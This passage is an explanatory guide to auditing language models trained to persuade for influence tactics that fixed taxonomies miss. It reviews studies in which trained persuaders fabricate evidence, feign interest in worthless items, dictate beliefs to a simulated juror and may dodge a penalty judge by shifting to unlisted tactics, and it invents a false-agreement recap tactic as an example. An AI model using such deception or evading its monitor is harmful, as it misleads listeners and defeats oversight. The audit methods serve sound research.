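# Finding influence tactics that existing lists of persuasion techniques do not contain

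## Influence tactics, lists of tactics and trained persuaders

An influence tactic is a recurring conversational behavior that serves to change what another person believes or does, whether honestly or not. Social scientists have catalogued such tactics since the 1960s, and researchers now use the catalogues to label text written by language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some researchers also train language models specifically to persuade. Such a model may develop a tactic that no catalogue contains, and anyone who checks its conversations against a catalogue will then miss the tactic or mistake it for a familiar one. The methods for finding unlisted tactics come from text analysis, the social sciences and the study of what happens inside neural networks.

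Most tactics are ordinary. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) describes a friend who guilt-trips you into going to the pub, though you can't afford it, by implying that you would be a bad friend if you refused. Another tactic is the foot-in-the-door, in which a small request makes someone more likely to agree to a large one later. In an early study, psychologists telephoned housewives in California with a few questions about household products, then rang again three days later to ask whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards. These women agreed more than twice as often as women who heard only the large request. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) treat the technique as a way of gaining compliance without overt pressure. In the door-in-the-face, the speaker instead opens with a request that the other person will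 almost certainly refuse, then retreats to a more reasonable one.

The definition of a tactic is wider than the usual definition of persuasion. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational work on persuasion, follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in defining it as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, while that person stays free to choose. This leaves out threats, failed attempts and unintentional influence, all of which an audit of a language model needs to cover. A lie that fails is still worth finding, and an auditor can see a pattern recur in a model's conversations without settling whether the model intends anything.

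### Where the lists come from

A taxonomy, in this field, is a fixed list of named and defined tactics that someone uses to label text. The oldest ones come from research on compliance gaining, which asks how people get others to do things. Marwell and Schmitt (1967), in *Compliance-Gaining Behavior*, offered what they called a "preliminary list" of strategies. It had 16 techniques, and according to Muir and colleagues its framework was an existing theory of the sources of social power. The psychologist David Buss later assembled 82 acts of influence from close relationships and reduced them to 12 by factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items which vary together. Robert Cialdini went for brevity. His six principles hold that people return favours, stick to their commitments, follow what others do, defer to authority, go along with those they like and want what is scarce. (A later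 edition of his book added a seventh, unity.)

These scholars did not agree on how to build a list or what belongs in it. *A Multidimensional Scaling Validation of an Inductively-Derived Set of Compliance-Gaining Strategies* (1981) argued that a list is more valid and reliable when researchers derive it from messages people compose. By 1994 the communication researchers Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole had counted more than 820 strategies in the academic literature and cut them to 64, according to Changing Minds' *Kellerman and Cole's 64 Compliance-gaining Strategies*. They subtitled their article "Taxonomic disorder and strategic confusion". A cut of that size suggests that much of the literature consisted of the same few dozen strategies, split, merged or renamed.

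The lists now in use on AI text descend from this literature. Chen and Yang (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, wanted a short list that would work across settings. They started from the psychological theory that people sometimes weigh an argument properly and sometimes rely on surface cues. Five of their eight strategies (commitment, emotion, politeness, reciprocity, scarcity) work through cues, and the other three (credibility, evidence, impact) require the reader to evaluate something. Four research assistants labelled sentences from online requests for loans and free pizza. Their agreement on a shared set of 400 sentences averaged between 0.54 and 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they often disagreed even with only eight broad categories. In each of the three collections of requests, Chen and Yang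 merged the rarest strategies into "Other".

The longer list, in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024), has 40 techniques drawn from psychology, communication, sociology, marketing and earlier language-processing work, including Chen and Yang's. Each technique has a name, a definition and an example in which someone uses it to get a smoker to quit. In the example for "logical appeal", the persuader tells the smoker that each cigarette takes 11 minutes off a life. Zeng and colleagues say they sort the techniques into 13 broader strategies, but their table has 15 headings. They class 31 techniques as ethical and nine as unethical, including threats, false promises, rumours and creating dependency.

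The list was compiled for rewording harmful requests so that a language model would comply with them, so the persuasion was aimed at machines. Muir and colleagues object that the list suits writing prompts better than dialogue. The objection has some force, because the foot-in-the-door technique needs at least two requests with an answer in between. Their alternative has 42 techniques under seven strategies. They screened 2,129 records, took techniques from 34 articles and kept those that appeared in several kinds of conversation. That filter is sensible for a general-purpose list, but it excludes any technique peculiar to one setting.

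The lists differ even where they use the same term. Cialdini uses "commitment" for the listener's desire to stay consistent with an earlier promise, while Chen and Yang use it for something the persuader displays, as when a lender writes that he has just lent to a donut shop. Scarcity for Cialdini concerns a limited offer, but Chen and Yang also count a writer's urgent need, such as not having eaten for two days. Muir and colleagues include humour and anger, which Zeng and colleagues do not. A tactic missing from the list a researcher is using may therefore appear on another. Bozdag and colleagues conclude that the field still has no unified framework, and note that most work on classifying strategies has dealt with persuasion by humans.

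### Training a persuader

The persuader is the model that tries to influence, and the listener is the real or simulated person it addresses. The persuader's policy is the rule that determines its next words from the conversation so far. In a language model, this rule consists of the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning adjusts them by trial and error. The model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training shifts the weights to make attempts with high rewards more likely. Thousands of practice conversations with real people would be slow and expensive, so researchers use a second language model as a simulated listener and base the reward on its reactions.

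Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, use about the simplest reward for belief change. After each reply they ask the listener model how far it agrees with the claim under discussion, from 0 to 4. Language models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite, so they ask about the opposite as well and combine the two ratings:

agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

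Suppose the listener first rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3, which gives an agreement of 0.25. After the persuader speaks and the listener answers, both ratings are 2, so agreement is 0.5. Agreement rose by 0.25 out of a possible 0.75, so the persuader's turn gets a reward of one third. If agreement had fallen, the reward would have been negative. Additional rewards help maintain format and quality, and a penalty grows as the persuader's wording moves away from that of a reference model, normally the same model before any optimization for influence.

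The more recent *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated listener a hidden psychological profile, such as that of a person who resists anything that feels like pressure, however good the argument. After each reply, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener model three yes-or-no questions, including whether it is more open to the proposal than before. The probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the questions, serves as the measure of the listener's current belief, and the persuader's reward is half the change since the last turn. The final decision adds 3 for acceptance or subtracts 3 for rejection, with smaller values for outcomes in between. Training went through 1,800 scenarios twice, with four conversations per scenario each time, for a total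 of about 14,400 conversations. On new scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of cases, compared with 25.8% for the best model without such training.

Neither team scripts the persuasion. In the newer set-up, by Liu and colleagues, the persuader "may adopt any conversational strategy". A reward for belief change treats a sound argument and a trick the same if they change the listener's belief equally. Liu and colleagues slightly offset this by having a further model score the persuader's strategy over the whole conversation. One of the three questions also asks the listener whether the strategies are suitable, but none asks whether the listener felt pressured.

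This is why a trained persuader might use tactics that no existing list contains. The lists consist of tactics that researchers have seen people use on each other or have derived from theories about people. The training procedure doesn't use these lists, and it gives the model far more practice on a single, unchanging listener than any salesman gets. Any tactic that works on that listener can become more common in the model's behavior, whether or not it is on a list.

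### The negotiation agents of 2017

In an early case of this kind, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) had two parties bargain by chat over how to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each party had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. They then trained one copy further against a second, fixed copy over 4,086 simulated conversations, with its points as the only reward. Some versions also planned ahead. Before each turn, the program drafted ten candidate messages, simulated how the conversation might continue after each one and sent the message with the best expected score.

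In one dialogue with a human, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the four books and one ball were worth nothing to it. The agent first offered the human the ball in return for the hats and books. When the human refused, the agent asked for only the hats, which looked like a concession but earned it the full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues found numerous such cases of feigned interest in a worthless item when they analysed the dialogues. Identifying the feint requires knowing the agent's private values, because the opening message reads like an ordinary offer.

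Their explanation of why planning for reward can favour deceit applies to persuaders generally. The people in the original dialogues were mostly honest, so a model that imitates them gives deceptive lines a low probability. Those lines may still earn a high reward, so choosing lines by reward can make deception more common.

The case is good evidence that deception can emerge without anyone designing it, but weaker evidence for new tactics. Lewis and colleagues do not report how often the agent feinted, or how often people or the model that only imitated them did the same. The agent in the published dialogue combined reinforcement learning with planning, so training alone may not explain the feint. The feint is also an old haggling tactic. A labeller who had the 40-technique list and knew the private values could call it a door-in-the-face with some misrepresentation.

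The same agents also tended to rephrase one demand turn after turn, and they opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" before making a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that "I agree" seemed to help an offer through because, in the human dialogues, it usually came near the end, when the partner rarely bargained further. Human partners found this frustrating. The agent with both training and planning scored 8.3 points to 4.2 against the fixed model and closed 94.4% of its deals, but against people it scored 4.6 to 4.2 and closed 57.2%. Some of its behavior was evidently fitted to the simulated partner. A simulator artifact is a pattern that influences the simulated listener through a quirk of that model and would not influence people.

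Something similar may have happened in one of the experiments by Han and colleagues. Plain reinforcement learning made a small Qwen model more persuasive towards the listener it had trained on but less persuasive towards Phi-4, which was not used in its training. A Llama model trained the same way became more persuasive towards both, so the problem is not inevitable.

### Grades of novelty

A search for unlisted tactics produces candidates, which are patterns that someone has described but nobody has yet confirmed. A candidate is new to the list if the taxonomy in use does not contain it. It is a new combination if its parts are known but no list describes how the persuader joins, times or targets them. It is new to the literature if no published catalogue contains it under any name. Humour is new only in the first sense, as an addition to Zeng's list. The false "I agree" might be new in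 a stronger sense, but the older literature alone contains more than 820 strategies, so nobody should claim this without tests.

Training may mostly amplify tactics everyone already knows. The starting model learned to write from human text, so it starts with human tactics. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model happens to produce during practice, and the drift penalty discourages odd language. The simulated listener can also favor familiar tactics. Liu and colleagues built theirs from established psychology, and each kind of resistance has a textbook remedy, such as evidence for the entrenched believer or a face-saving way out for someone whose identity is at stake. A persuader that succeeds with such a listener has probably learned these remedies. Han and colleagues describe their trained persuader as more logical, less repetitive and more attentive to the opponent, all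 familiar strengths in a persuader. If a persuader differs from its starting model only in fabricating more often, it is making more use of a tactic that Zeng and colleagues already list as false information.

A tactic can be both amplified and novel, though. "I agree" and counter-offers were both common in the dialogues that the negotiation agents learned from, but putting one straight after the other was odd.

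## How lists of tactics hide new ones

Suppose an auditor wants to know which tactics appear in several thousand messages from the 2017 negotiation agents. The auditor could use closed-set labelling, in which a person or language model assigns each message to one or more categories from an existing taxonomy. Alternatively, the auditor could use open coding, in which the labeller freely describes what each message does and someone later groups the descriptions into categories.

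Closed-set labelling with Zeng's list would probably put the false "I agree" under "negotiation", which covers trading favors or resources. That label is correct for a counter-offer, but the totals would not show that the agents claimed to accept just before making one. Open coding is more likely to catch this, but researchers usually turn their open codes into a fixed list before counting, and they can lose a tactic in that step.

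### The nearest name

Some invented numbers show how much a label can hide. Before training, a tactic that the list lacks appears in 0.6% of a persuader's turns. After training it appears in 3.0%, five times as many. The labeller has to choose from the list and calls 60% of these turns "commitment", while the other 40% end up under various other names. Genuine uses of commitment stay at 7.64% of turns throughout. The total for the label is then:

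before training: 7.64 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 8.0%

after training: 7.64 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 9.4%

The auditor sees a mild rise in a well-known tactic. With 2,000 turns from each model, the rise is about 1.6 standard errors, which most researchers would treat as noise. A direct count of the new tactic would show a rise of 5.7 standard errors. (Both figures assume that turns are independent. Turns from the same conversation resemble each other, so the real evidence would be weaker in both cases.)

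The change is easier to see among the turns that share a label. Before training, fewer than one in 20 turns labelled "commitment" contain the new tactic, and afterwards almost one in five do. Reading 30 turns from each label, before and after training, might therefore reveal changes that the totals don't show.

A labeller who may also answer "none of these" can lose a tactic in a different way. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected 3,563 conversations in which an advisor, usually a language model but sometimes another participant, tried to talk someone into a particular answer to a reasoning question. GPT-5.5 then labelled every conversation, and its instructions allowed only tags from a supplied list or no tag.

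In the experiment with both human and language-model advisors, the models used mathematics in 59% of conversations and the humans in 13%. The models also more often used scientific principles, analogies, flattery and acknowledgment of the other person's view. By these tags, the human advisors used few tactics, yet they won agreement in 65% of trials, compared with 83% for the models. The humans may have argued more plainly, since their messages had a median length of 56 characters, compared with 237 for the models. But Jones and colleagues developed the list from conversations with language-model advisors, and they warn that it might miss strategies that people favor. The tags alone can't show which explanation is right. An auditor who builds a list from the starting model's conversations and applies it to the trained persuader has the same problem.

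### Lists that come from asking a model

A quick way to get a list is to ask a language model how it would persuade someone. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, used such a list to study why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. GPT-4o rated the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 strategies, such as citing credible sources, telling stories and building rapport. The strategies came from the analysis code of an earlier study, for which the researchers had repeatedly asked GPT-4 Turbo how it would talk a believer out of a conspiracy theory and kept the answers that recurred.

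A list like this records what a model writes about persuasion, which may differ from what it does in a conversation. Keeping only the recurring answers also favors the most standard ones. The gap between what a model describes and what it does could be even wider for a model trained to persuade, because the training rewards messages that change the listener's beliefs and does nothing to make the model better at describing its own habits.

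Statistics computed from the ratings can make such a list look more complete than it is. Costello and colleagues reduced the 16 ratings to five broad components, which together account for 76% of the variance in those ratings. A tactic missing from the list couldn't lower that figure, however common it was.

Their main conclusion comes from an experiment that varied the AI's instructions at random, so it doesn't depend on the list. With the usual instructions, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The list is more of a limitation when explaining those 3.8 points. Some of that drop may not come from persuasion, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in their second experiment among people who chatted about something unrelated. To explain the rest, reading the conversations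 without a fixed list would help more than rating them on 16 strategies chosen in advance.

Elsewhere in the same study, Costello and colleagues did build categories from the data. They extracted the factual claims from the AI's messages and developed six types of claim from them. They also asked participants why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them, and formed 15 categories by combining their own reading of the answers with suggestions from a model given the same answers.

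### Merging and pruning

Open coding produces too many descriptions to count each one separately. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to replies that change it. They had a language model name the strategies in each reply in one or two words, which gave more than 1,700 phrases. A model then sorted the phrases into groups. The researchers combined and reorganized the groups and removed any with fewer than ten instances. Ten categories remained, and a model reclassified the replies using only those ten.

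The two-word limit loses information before anyone starts grouping the descriptions. The false "I agree" becomes "expressing agreement", and the counter-offer that follows it becomes "making counter-offer". Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows the odd combination of the two.

Merging tactics into one category can also hide whether each one works. One of the ten categories, "emotional appeals and manipulation", combines emotional language, personal attacks and rhetorical questions. Its estimated effect on winning a badge is almost zero, with a coefficient of +0.02, compared with +0.86 for conceding and compromising. The three tactics may each have little effect, or their effects may cancel out, for example if rhetorical questions help and personal attacks hurt.

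The ten-instance rule makes sense for the analysis Freeborn and colleagues wanted to do, since nobody can estimate a strategy's effect from a handful of cases, but it is a poor rule for finding new tactics. In the invented example above, 1,500 turns from the starting model would contain about nine uses of the new tactic, too few for it to be listed. The same number of turns from the trained persuader would contain about 45, which is enough. Anyone building a list for an audit should therefore include the trained persuader's conversations and check whether a rare pattern has become more common before discarding it.

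Relying on theory can also leave tactics off a list. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, wanted a taxonomy of deceptive persuasion by language models, but recognized that theory alone might miss strategies peculiar to these models. They therefore worked from 3,360 arguments of about 250 words each, written by 20 models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. Two people and three language models coded each set of arguments. Each coder named the main deceptive pattern in an argument, explained it and quoted the passage that showed it. No model coded arguments from its own family, because it might have reinforced its own habits of expression.

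This produced 79 candidate strategies, which five experts then filtered using two theories. A candidate had to appeal to reason, emotion or credibility, the three modes of classical rhetoric. It also had to falsify, conceal or blur information, the three kinds of distortion in information manipulation theory, a theory of deception. The experts merged the remaining candidates into eight strategies.

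Much of the reduction from 79 candidates to eight was probably harmless, because the candidates came from four separate sets of arguments and must have overlapped a good deal. Filtering for deception also suits a study of deception. But the filter undoes some of the earlier precaution, because the experts would have removed any pattern that fitted neither theory, and such a pattern would have been the most interesting one to find. The experts agreed closely about which candidates to keep (0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa), but they were agreeing about which candidates fitted the theories.

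Coding only the main pattern in each argument also leaves out secondary ones, and studying single messages leaves out tactics that take several turns. Reading the arguments still turned up "uncertainty exploitation", one of the eight strategies. No entry in Zeng's list has that name, and the strategy was among those that most influenced the 602 people in the experiment that followed.

### Tactics that coders disagree about

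The list that Jones and colleagues used began as 50 candidates from open coding. Two trained raters looked for all 50 in 140 conversations. The researchers kept the 25 candidates with adequate agreement and grouped them into 14 categories, four of which describe the listener. They dropped three candidates that neither rater marked and 22 that at least one rater had marked but on which agreement was too low.

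Disagreement often means that a definition is vague, and counts based on a label that coders can't apply consistently are worth little. But Cohen's kappa also tends to be low for anything rare. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each find a tactic in five of the 140 conversations, and two of those conversations are the same. They give the same answer for 134 conversations, or 95.7%. Two raters who each marked five conversations at random would agree on 93.1%, so kappa is only 0.38. Similarly, in the actual ratings, the raters agreed in 96% of conversations about whether the advisor had given up, but kappa was 0.48.

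New tactics are likely to be rare at first, and coders have no textbook example to compare them with. A real tactic may therefore start with low agreement between coders (a low kappa), as a muddled idea would. Researchers can tell the two apart by sharpening the definition and having the coders label more cases, ideally from a model that uses the suspected tactic often.

Jones and colleagues made one exception, which proved useful. They kept "misleading statements", a category that includes misleading omissions and misdirection, although its kappa of 0.36 would have failed a strict cut-off. When they analysed all the tags together, it was one of only two that predicted successful persuasion, with an odds ratio of 1.58 against 1.83 for flattery. But the label is noisy, and only flattery still predicted success when they analysed opening moves alone, so the association is not firm evidence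 that misleading people worked.

### A persuader trained on Old Bailey trials

These problems matter most when researchers use a list to follow a model through training. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did this with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which they trained to win criminal trials. The cases come from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The trained model plays the prosecutor and argues for conviction over three rounds to a larger Qwen model, which plays a juror. The prosecutor has a numbered list of evidence that the juror can't see. After each round, the juror estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty. Because the evidence is fixed, an auditor can check whether the prosecutor has made something up.

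The model was trained for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested on another 100. Training used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same case and training favors those that score above the group's average. The reward was the juror's final probability of guilt minus the starting probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

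The models became much more persuasive. Against a "stubborn" juror who started at 10%, the average rise in the probability of guilt went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, where 0.9 is the maximum. The number of what Wei and colleagues call misaligned strategies, which distort the truth or coerce the listener, rose by more than 25% per game. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, one with a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and the other with a nutritionist advising a patient.

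In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained Qwen3-4B invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from a pub, timed to the minute. No court of the period could have had such a video. Wei and colleagues had told the simulated juror that any evidence the prosecutor reveals is always true, so it had little reason to doubt either item. Human jurors might be harder to fool, so fabrication this crude may be partly a result of using a simulated juror.

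To audit the conversations, Wei and colleagues started from Zeng's 40 techniques and replaced one of them, "exploiting weakness", with three:

- **Belief coercion:** the persuader dictates what the listener should believe, for example by stating the probability they ought to reach.
- **Authority impersonation:** the persuader speaks as an official who is entitled to give the listener orders.
- **Procedural manipulation:** the persuader misstates the rules of the decision, for example by shifting the burden of proof to the defendant.

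This gave 42 strategies, 31 of them aligned and 11 misaligned. Wei and colleagues justify the change only by saying it would "better characterize model behavior" in their setting, and they do not describe how they arrived at the three categories. The new categories look more like additions, although they present the change as a refinement. Zeng's "exploiting weakness" means taking advantage of someone's vulnerabilities or insecurities. A prosecutor who announces that the probability of guilt is now over 90%, or who misstates the burden of proof, isn't doing that.

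Belief coercion was not among the original 40 techniques, yet it was one of the three strategies that increased most during training, along with false information and misrepresentation. A labeller using only that list would have had to put it under a name that fits poorly or leave it out, which would have made one of the main effects of the training hard to see. It is unclear whether belief coercion would work on people, because the juror's next task was to write down a probability, and a language model that has just read "over 90%" may partly copy the number.

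Wei and colleagues also examined which strategies were associated with success in 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror. They correlated the presence of each of the 42 strategies with the juror's final belief, after removing average differences between cases and between combinations of model and prompt. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, but so did logical appeal and anchoring. Because this kind of analysis includes only listed strategies, if an unlisted tactic usually accompanied misrepresentation, its effect would be attributed to misrepresentation.

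Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing fabricated claims when Wei and colleagues asked them whether the claims were true. They also made more mistakes in the role of prosecutor than when asked directly. But poor recognition can't be the whole cause, because the models kept using about as many misaligned strategies even after extra training made them almost perfect at spotting fabrications.

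### Penalizing the listed tactics

Instructions didn't solve the problem either. Wei and colleagues gave the persuader all 42 definitions and forbade the 11 misaligned strategies. Before reinforcement learning, these instructions reduced their use by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one, but training the models to change beliefs soon brought the strategies back. In one conversation, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then relied on an invented letter in its argument.

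Penalties had a larger effect. A judge model checked each conversation for the 11 strategies, and each one it found reduced the persuader's reward by 0.3. After 200 steps, the average number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger. The reductions were 72.1% and 60.5% when the models had first learned from clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini. The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion. It also limited the gains in persuasion. The juror's belief shift improved by 26% to 27% without the examples, and by 31.0% and 48.5% with them.

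The same Qwen model served as juror, penalty judge and auditor of the results, so the audit measured success with the same list and judge that had defined the penalty. The fall shows that the persuaders made less use of the tactics that this judge recognizes from this list, but not whether they moved to tactics outside it. This limitation is an inference from the design. Wei and colleagues report no such shift, though they note that their taxonomy isn't exhaustive.

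The persuader had an incentive to shift to unlisted tactics. Against the stubborn juror, it could gain at most 0.9, so the penalties for using three listed tactics would cancel even the largest gain. Unlisted tactics carried no penalty, but neither did better honest argument, which may explain the remaining improvement.

One tactic to look for is leaving out inconvenient facts. None of the 42 definitions clearly covers it, although Yeo and colleagues treat concealment as a form of deception and Jones and colleagues coded misleading omissions. The nearest category is "framing", which counts as aligned. In the case of the stolen clothes, one defendant's wife had testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself. A persuader trained with the penalty did not mention this in its first two rounds, and the juror's belief in guilt reached 0.82.

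This is fair within the game because the juror knows the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence. But Wei and colleagues used the same auditing method for the house seller, and a seller who doesn't mention that a house has no garage is more troubling. The persuader trained without a penalty also left out the wife's testimony, so this one case isn't evidence that the penalty caused the omission. Comparing omission rates with and without the penalty would be a simple way to test for that effect.

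Wei and colleagues had doctoral students in language processing review their judge's verdicts on 30 conversations. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts (kappa 0.81). That agreement is high, but they reviewed the judge's answers instead of labelling the conversations independently, which tends to raise agreement. The conversations came from the starting models and from models trained with the penalty, but none came from models trained for belief change alone, where the large increase in misaligned strategies occurred. The students also considered only the 11 listed strategies, so they had no occasion to report others. A second juror model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the findings reflect quirks of the original juror but doesn't address gaps in the list.

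### What fixed lists do well

Despite these problems, an audit needs a fixed list. Wei and colleagues could measure a rise of more than 25% in misaligned strategies only because they used the same categories before and after training. If coders had made up new categories at each stage, the rise might only have meant that they had started to draw finer distinctions. A fixed list also lets other researchers test whether the result holds for a new model.

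Comparing studies requires the same definitions of tactics as well as the same names. Wei and colleagues count "false information" only when the persuader invents a specific fact that isn't in the case file. Zeng's definition covers misinformation of any kind, so rates based on the two definitions aren't comparable.

Structured questions can also make labelling more accurate. Wei and colleagues found that their judge couldn't reliably identify fabrication when asked directly, so they had it extract the prosecutor's unsupported claims and sort them into predefined categories. Penalties also need definitions in advance, because a judge can't deduct reward for a tactic that nobody has described.

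Open coding tends to give old tactics new names, as seems to have happened in the compliance-gaining literature. A language model that can write 1,700 phrases about Reddit replies could quickly recreate that confusion. Finalizing the list before looking at the outcomes stops researchers from defining categories to fit striking results.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to start with open coding, in which coders describe the tactics they see without consulting a list. They read conversations from the starting model and the trained persuader without knowing which model produced each one. They describe each move in a full sentence that includes what the listener had just said, so that the descriptions record timing and combinations of moves. The auditor then compares the descriptions with the taxonomy, adds what is missing, and labels a fresh set of conversations with the extended list.

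The labelling step should still include an "other" category, in which the labeller quotes the passage and describes it in free text. The auditor can then see whether the category grows during training. In the invented example, if the labeller put the 40% of uses not labelled "commitment" in this category, they would make up 0.24% of turns before training and 1.2% after.

Wei and colleagues' check for fabrication already includes something similar. The judge records unsupported statements that don't invent a specific fact in a separate field, which the fabrication count ignores. The penalized persuader's denial that the locked room has any innocent explanation belongs in that field. Reading these entries would be an easy way to look for whatever replaced the penalized tactics. But labellers may prefer a familiar name to "other", so the auditor also needs to sample turns that were given ordinary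 labels.

When researchers have penalized the tactics on a list, someone should audit the result with a different judge and at least some open coding, which means labeling tactics without a preset list. A different judge using the same list would catch the first judge's mistakes but would still miss tactics that aren't on the list.

Researchers should log every merge and deletion, with the original description, a few quoted examples, the reason, and how many times each model used the tactic. This takes little work and makes the decisions reversible. Jones and colleagues have released their conversations, so another team could still search them for candidates that the reliability filter removed. In the invented example, the log would include the nine uses by the starting model and the 45 by the trained persuader, even if someone had deleted the category for being too small.

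## Preparing the transcripts

Before searching for unlisted tactics, an auditor has to decide which conversations to compare, how to divide them and which listeners to include. These decisions limit what any search can find. If the persuader uses a tactic only on anxious listeners, transcripts without anxious listeners won't contain it. A tactic that depends on what the listener just said may look harmless if the auditor separates the persuader's reply from the listener's message.

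### An invented fundraising experiment

This experiment is invented, but it resembles real research. PersuasionForGood is a collection of 1,017 online dialogues in which one person tries to get another to donate to the charity Save the Children. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a persuader trained for this task with ten-turn dialogues. The persuader chooses among 27 fixed strategies and normally takes its wording from the existing dialogues, so it might put known strategies in an unusual order but could hardly develop a new tactic.

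In the invented experiment the persuader writes freely. The auditor has 500 donation scenarios, each with its own simulated listener. The starting model and the trained persuader each hold four dialogues per scenario, and the persuader speaks five times in each dialogue:

500 × 4 × 5 = 10,000 persuader turns per model

During training, the persuader has learned a tactic that the auditor's taxonomy lacks. It sums up the conversation as if the listener had already agreed. Suppose a listener remarks that school meals sound like a good cause. The persuader answers, "So we've settled on $10 a month for school meals, starting in June." The listener never mentioned an amount or a date, but now has to correct this summary to refuse. The auditor doesn't know about the tactic and has to find it.

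### Choosing what to compare

The obvious comparison is between the starting model's transcripts and the trained persuader's, with the same scenarios, prompt and listener model. This can reveal anything that training changed, including habits that appear in every conversation. But training also changes things that aren't tactics. The trained persuader may write longer, more fluent messages, or talk about monthly payments where the starting model talked about hungry children. A search may report these differences first because they are the largest.

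Success is another confound, because a better persuader wins more agreement and so has more occasions to recap it honestly. The auditor therefore has to compare recaps made before the listener has agreed to anything.

Differences in conversation length can also mislead. In the study by Liu and colleagues, conversations averaged 5.7 turns with the trained persuader and 8.1 with its starting model. If both models asked exactly one question per conversation, questions would make up 17.5% of the trained persuader's turns and 12.3% of the starting model's, a rise of more than 40%. Fixing the number of turns, as in the fundraising experiment, avoids this problem. Otherwise, the auditor can compare turns at the same position, but later turns come only from conversations that lasted that long, which tend to involve more reluctant listeners.

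Paraphrasing helps separate tactics from style. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service assistants with hidden instructions to promote an option they would not normally recommend. They trained detectors to recognize replies that used a customer's vulnerability as a reason to accept the option, then had another model reword the replies to check whether the detectors relied on stock phrases. Rewording lowered the detectors' AUROC (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) by only 1.3 points, and by 3.2 when the paraphraser also had to avoid telltale phrases such as "given your". An auditor could reword both models' turns this way and see which differences remain.

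Comparing early and late checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, can show when a behavior appeared. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed a model as it learned Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and sometimes betray each other. The model increasingly sent duplicate messages, unsurprisingly, since most messages earned it a small reward. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward, so a behavior can evidently spread during training without helping the model.

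The same researchers compared this run with one that had failed to improve. Their classifier could first distinguish the two runs at the sixth batch of training, three batches before the rewards diverged. The difference was whether the model had learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game, which is useful to know but isn't an influence tactic.

Later checkpoints aren't always more persuasive. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, which gave extra weight to belief change, full acceptance on new scenarios fell from 25.0% to 17.5% between steps 60 and 80, while acceptance in training rose. A habit that became more common during those steps may have had little persuasive effect. The auditor should run every checkpoint on the same scenarios, since successive training batches usually contain different ones.

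One can also compare high-reward and low-reward dialogues from the trained persuader alone. This removes general differences between the two models, and the differences that remain may indicate what works. It also hides any tactic that the persuader uses in every conversation.

The main confound is the listener. Liu and colleagues' persuader won full acceptance from 63.9% of listeners whose identity was at stake, but from 23.5% of those torn between competing motives. A set of its most successful dialogues would therefore contain too many listeners of the first kind, along with whatever the persuader says to them. Comparing the four dialogues from one scenario removes this confound, provided their outcomes differ. In about a tenth of the groups of four in Liu and colleagues' main run, all four dialogues received the same final reward.

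The choice of reward matters even more. Liu and colleagues labelled 5,108 persuader messages with 13 kinds of move and estimated how each was associated with belief change and with acceptance. Open questions about the listener's concerns ranked first for belief change but had no significant association with acceptance. Practical details ranked first for acceptance and last for belief change. The two rankings were uncorrelated, so auditors will find different tactics depending on which measure they use to sort dialogues. Neither ranking shows that a move caused the outcome. Recaps, for example, would be common in successful fundraising dialogues simply because people sum up after an agreement.

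For the fundraising experiment, it is best to begin by comparing the starting model with the trained persuader, because this comparison doesn't assume that the tactic works or that its use varies. The other two comparisons are more useful once a candidate tactic has been found, to check when it appeared and whether it is associated with success.

### Sentences, turns and whole dialogues

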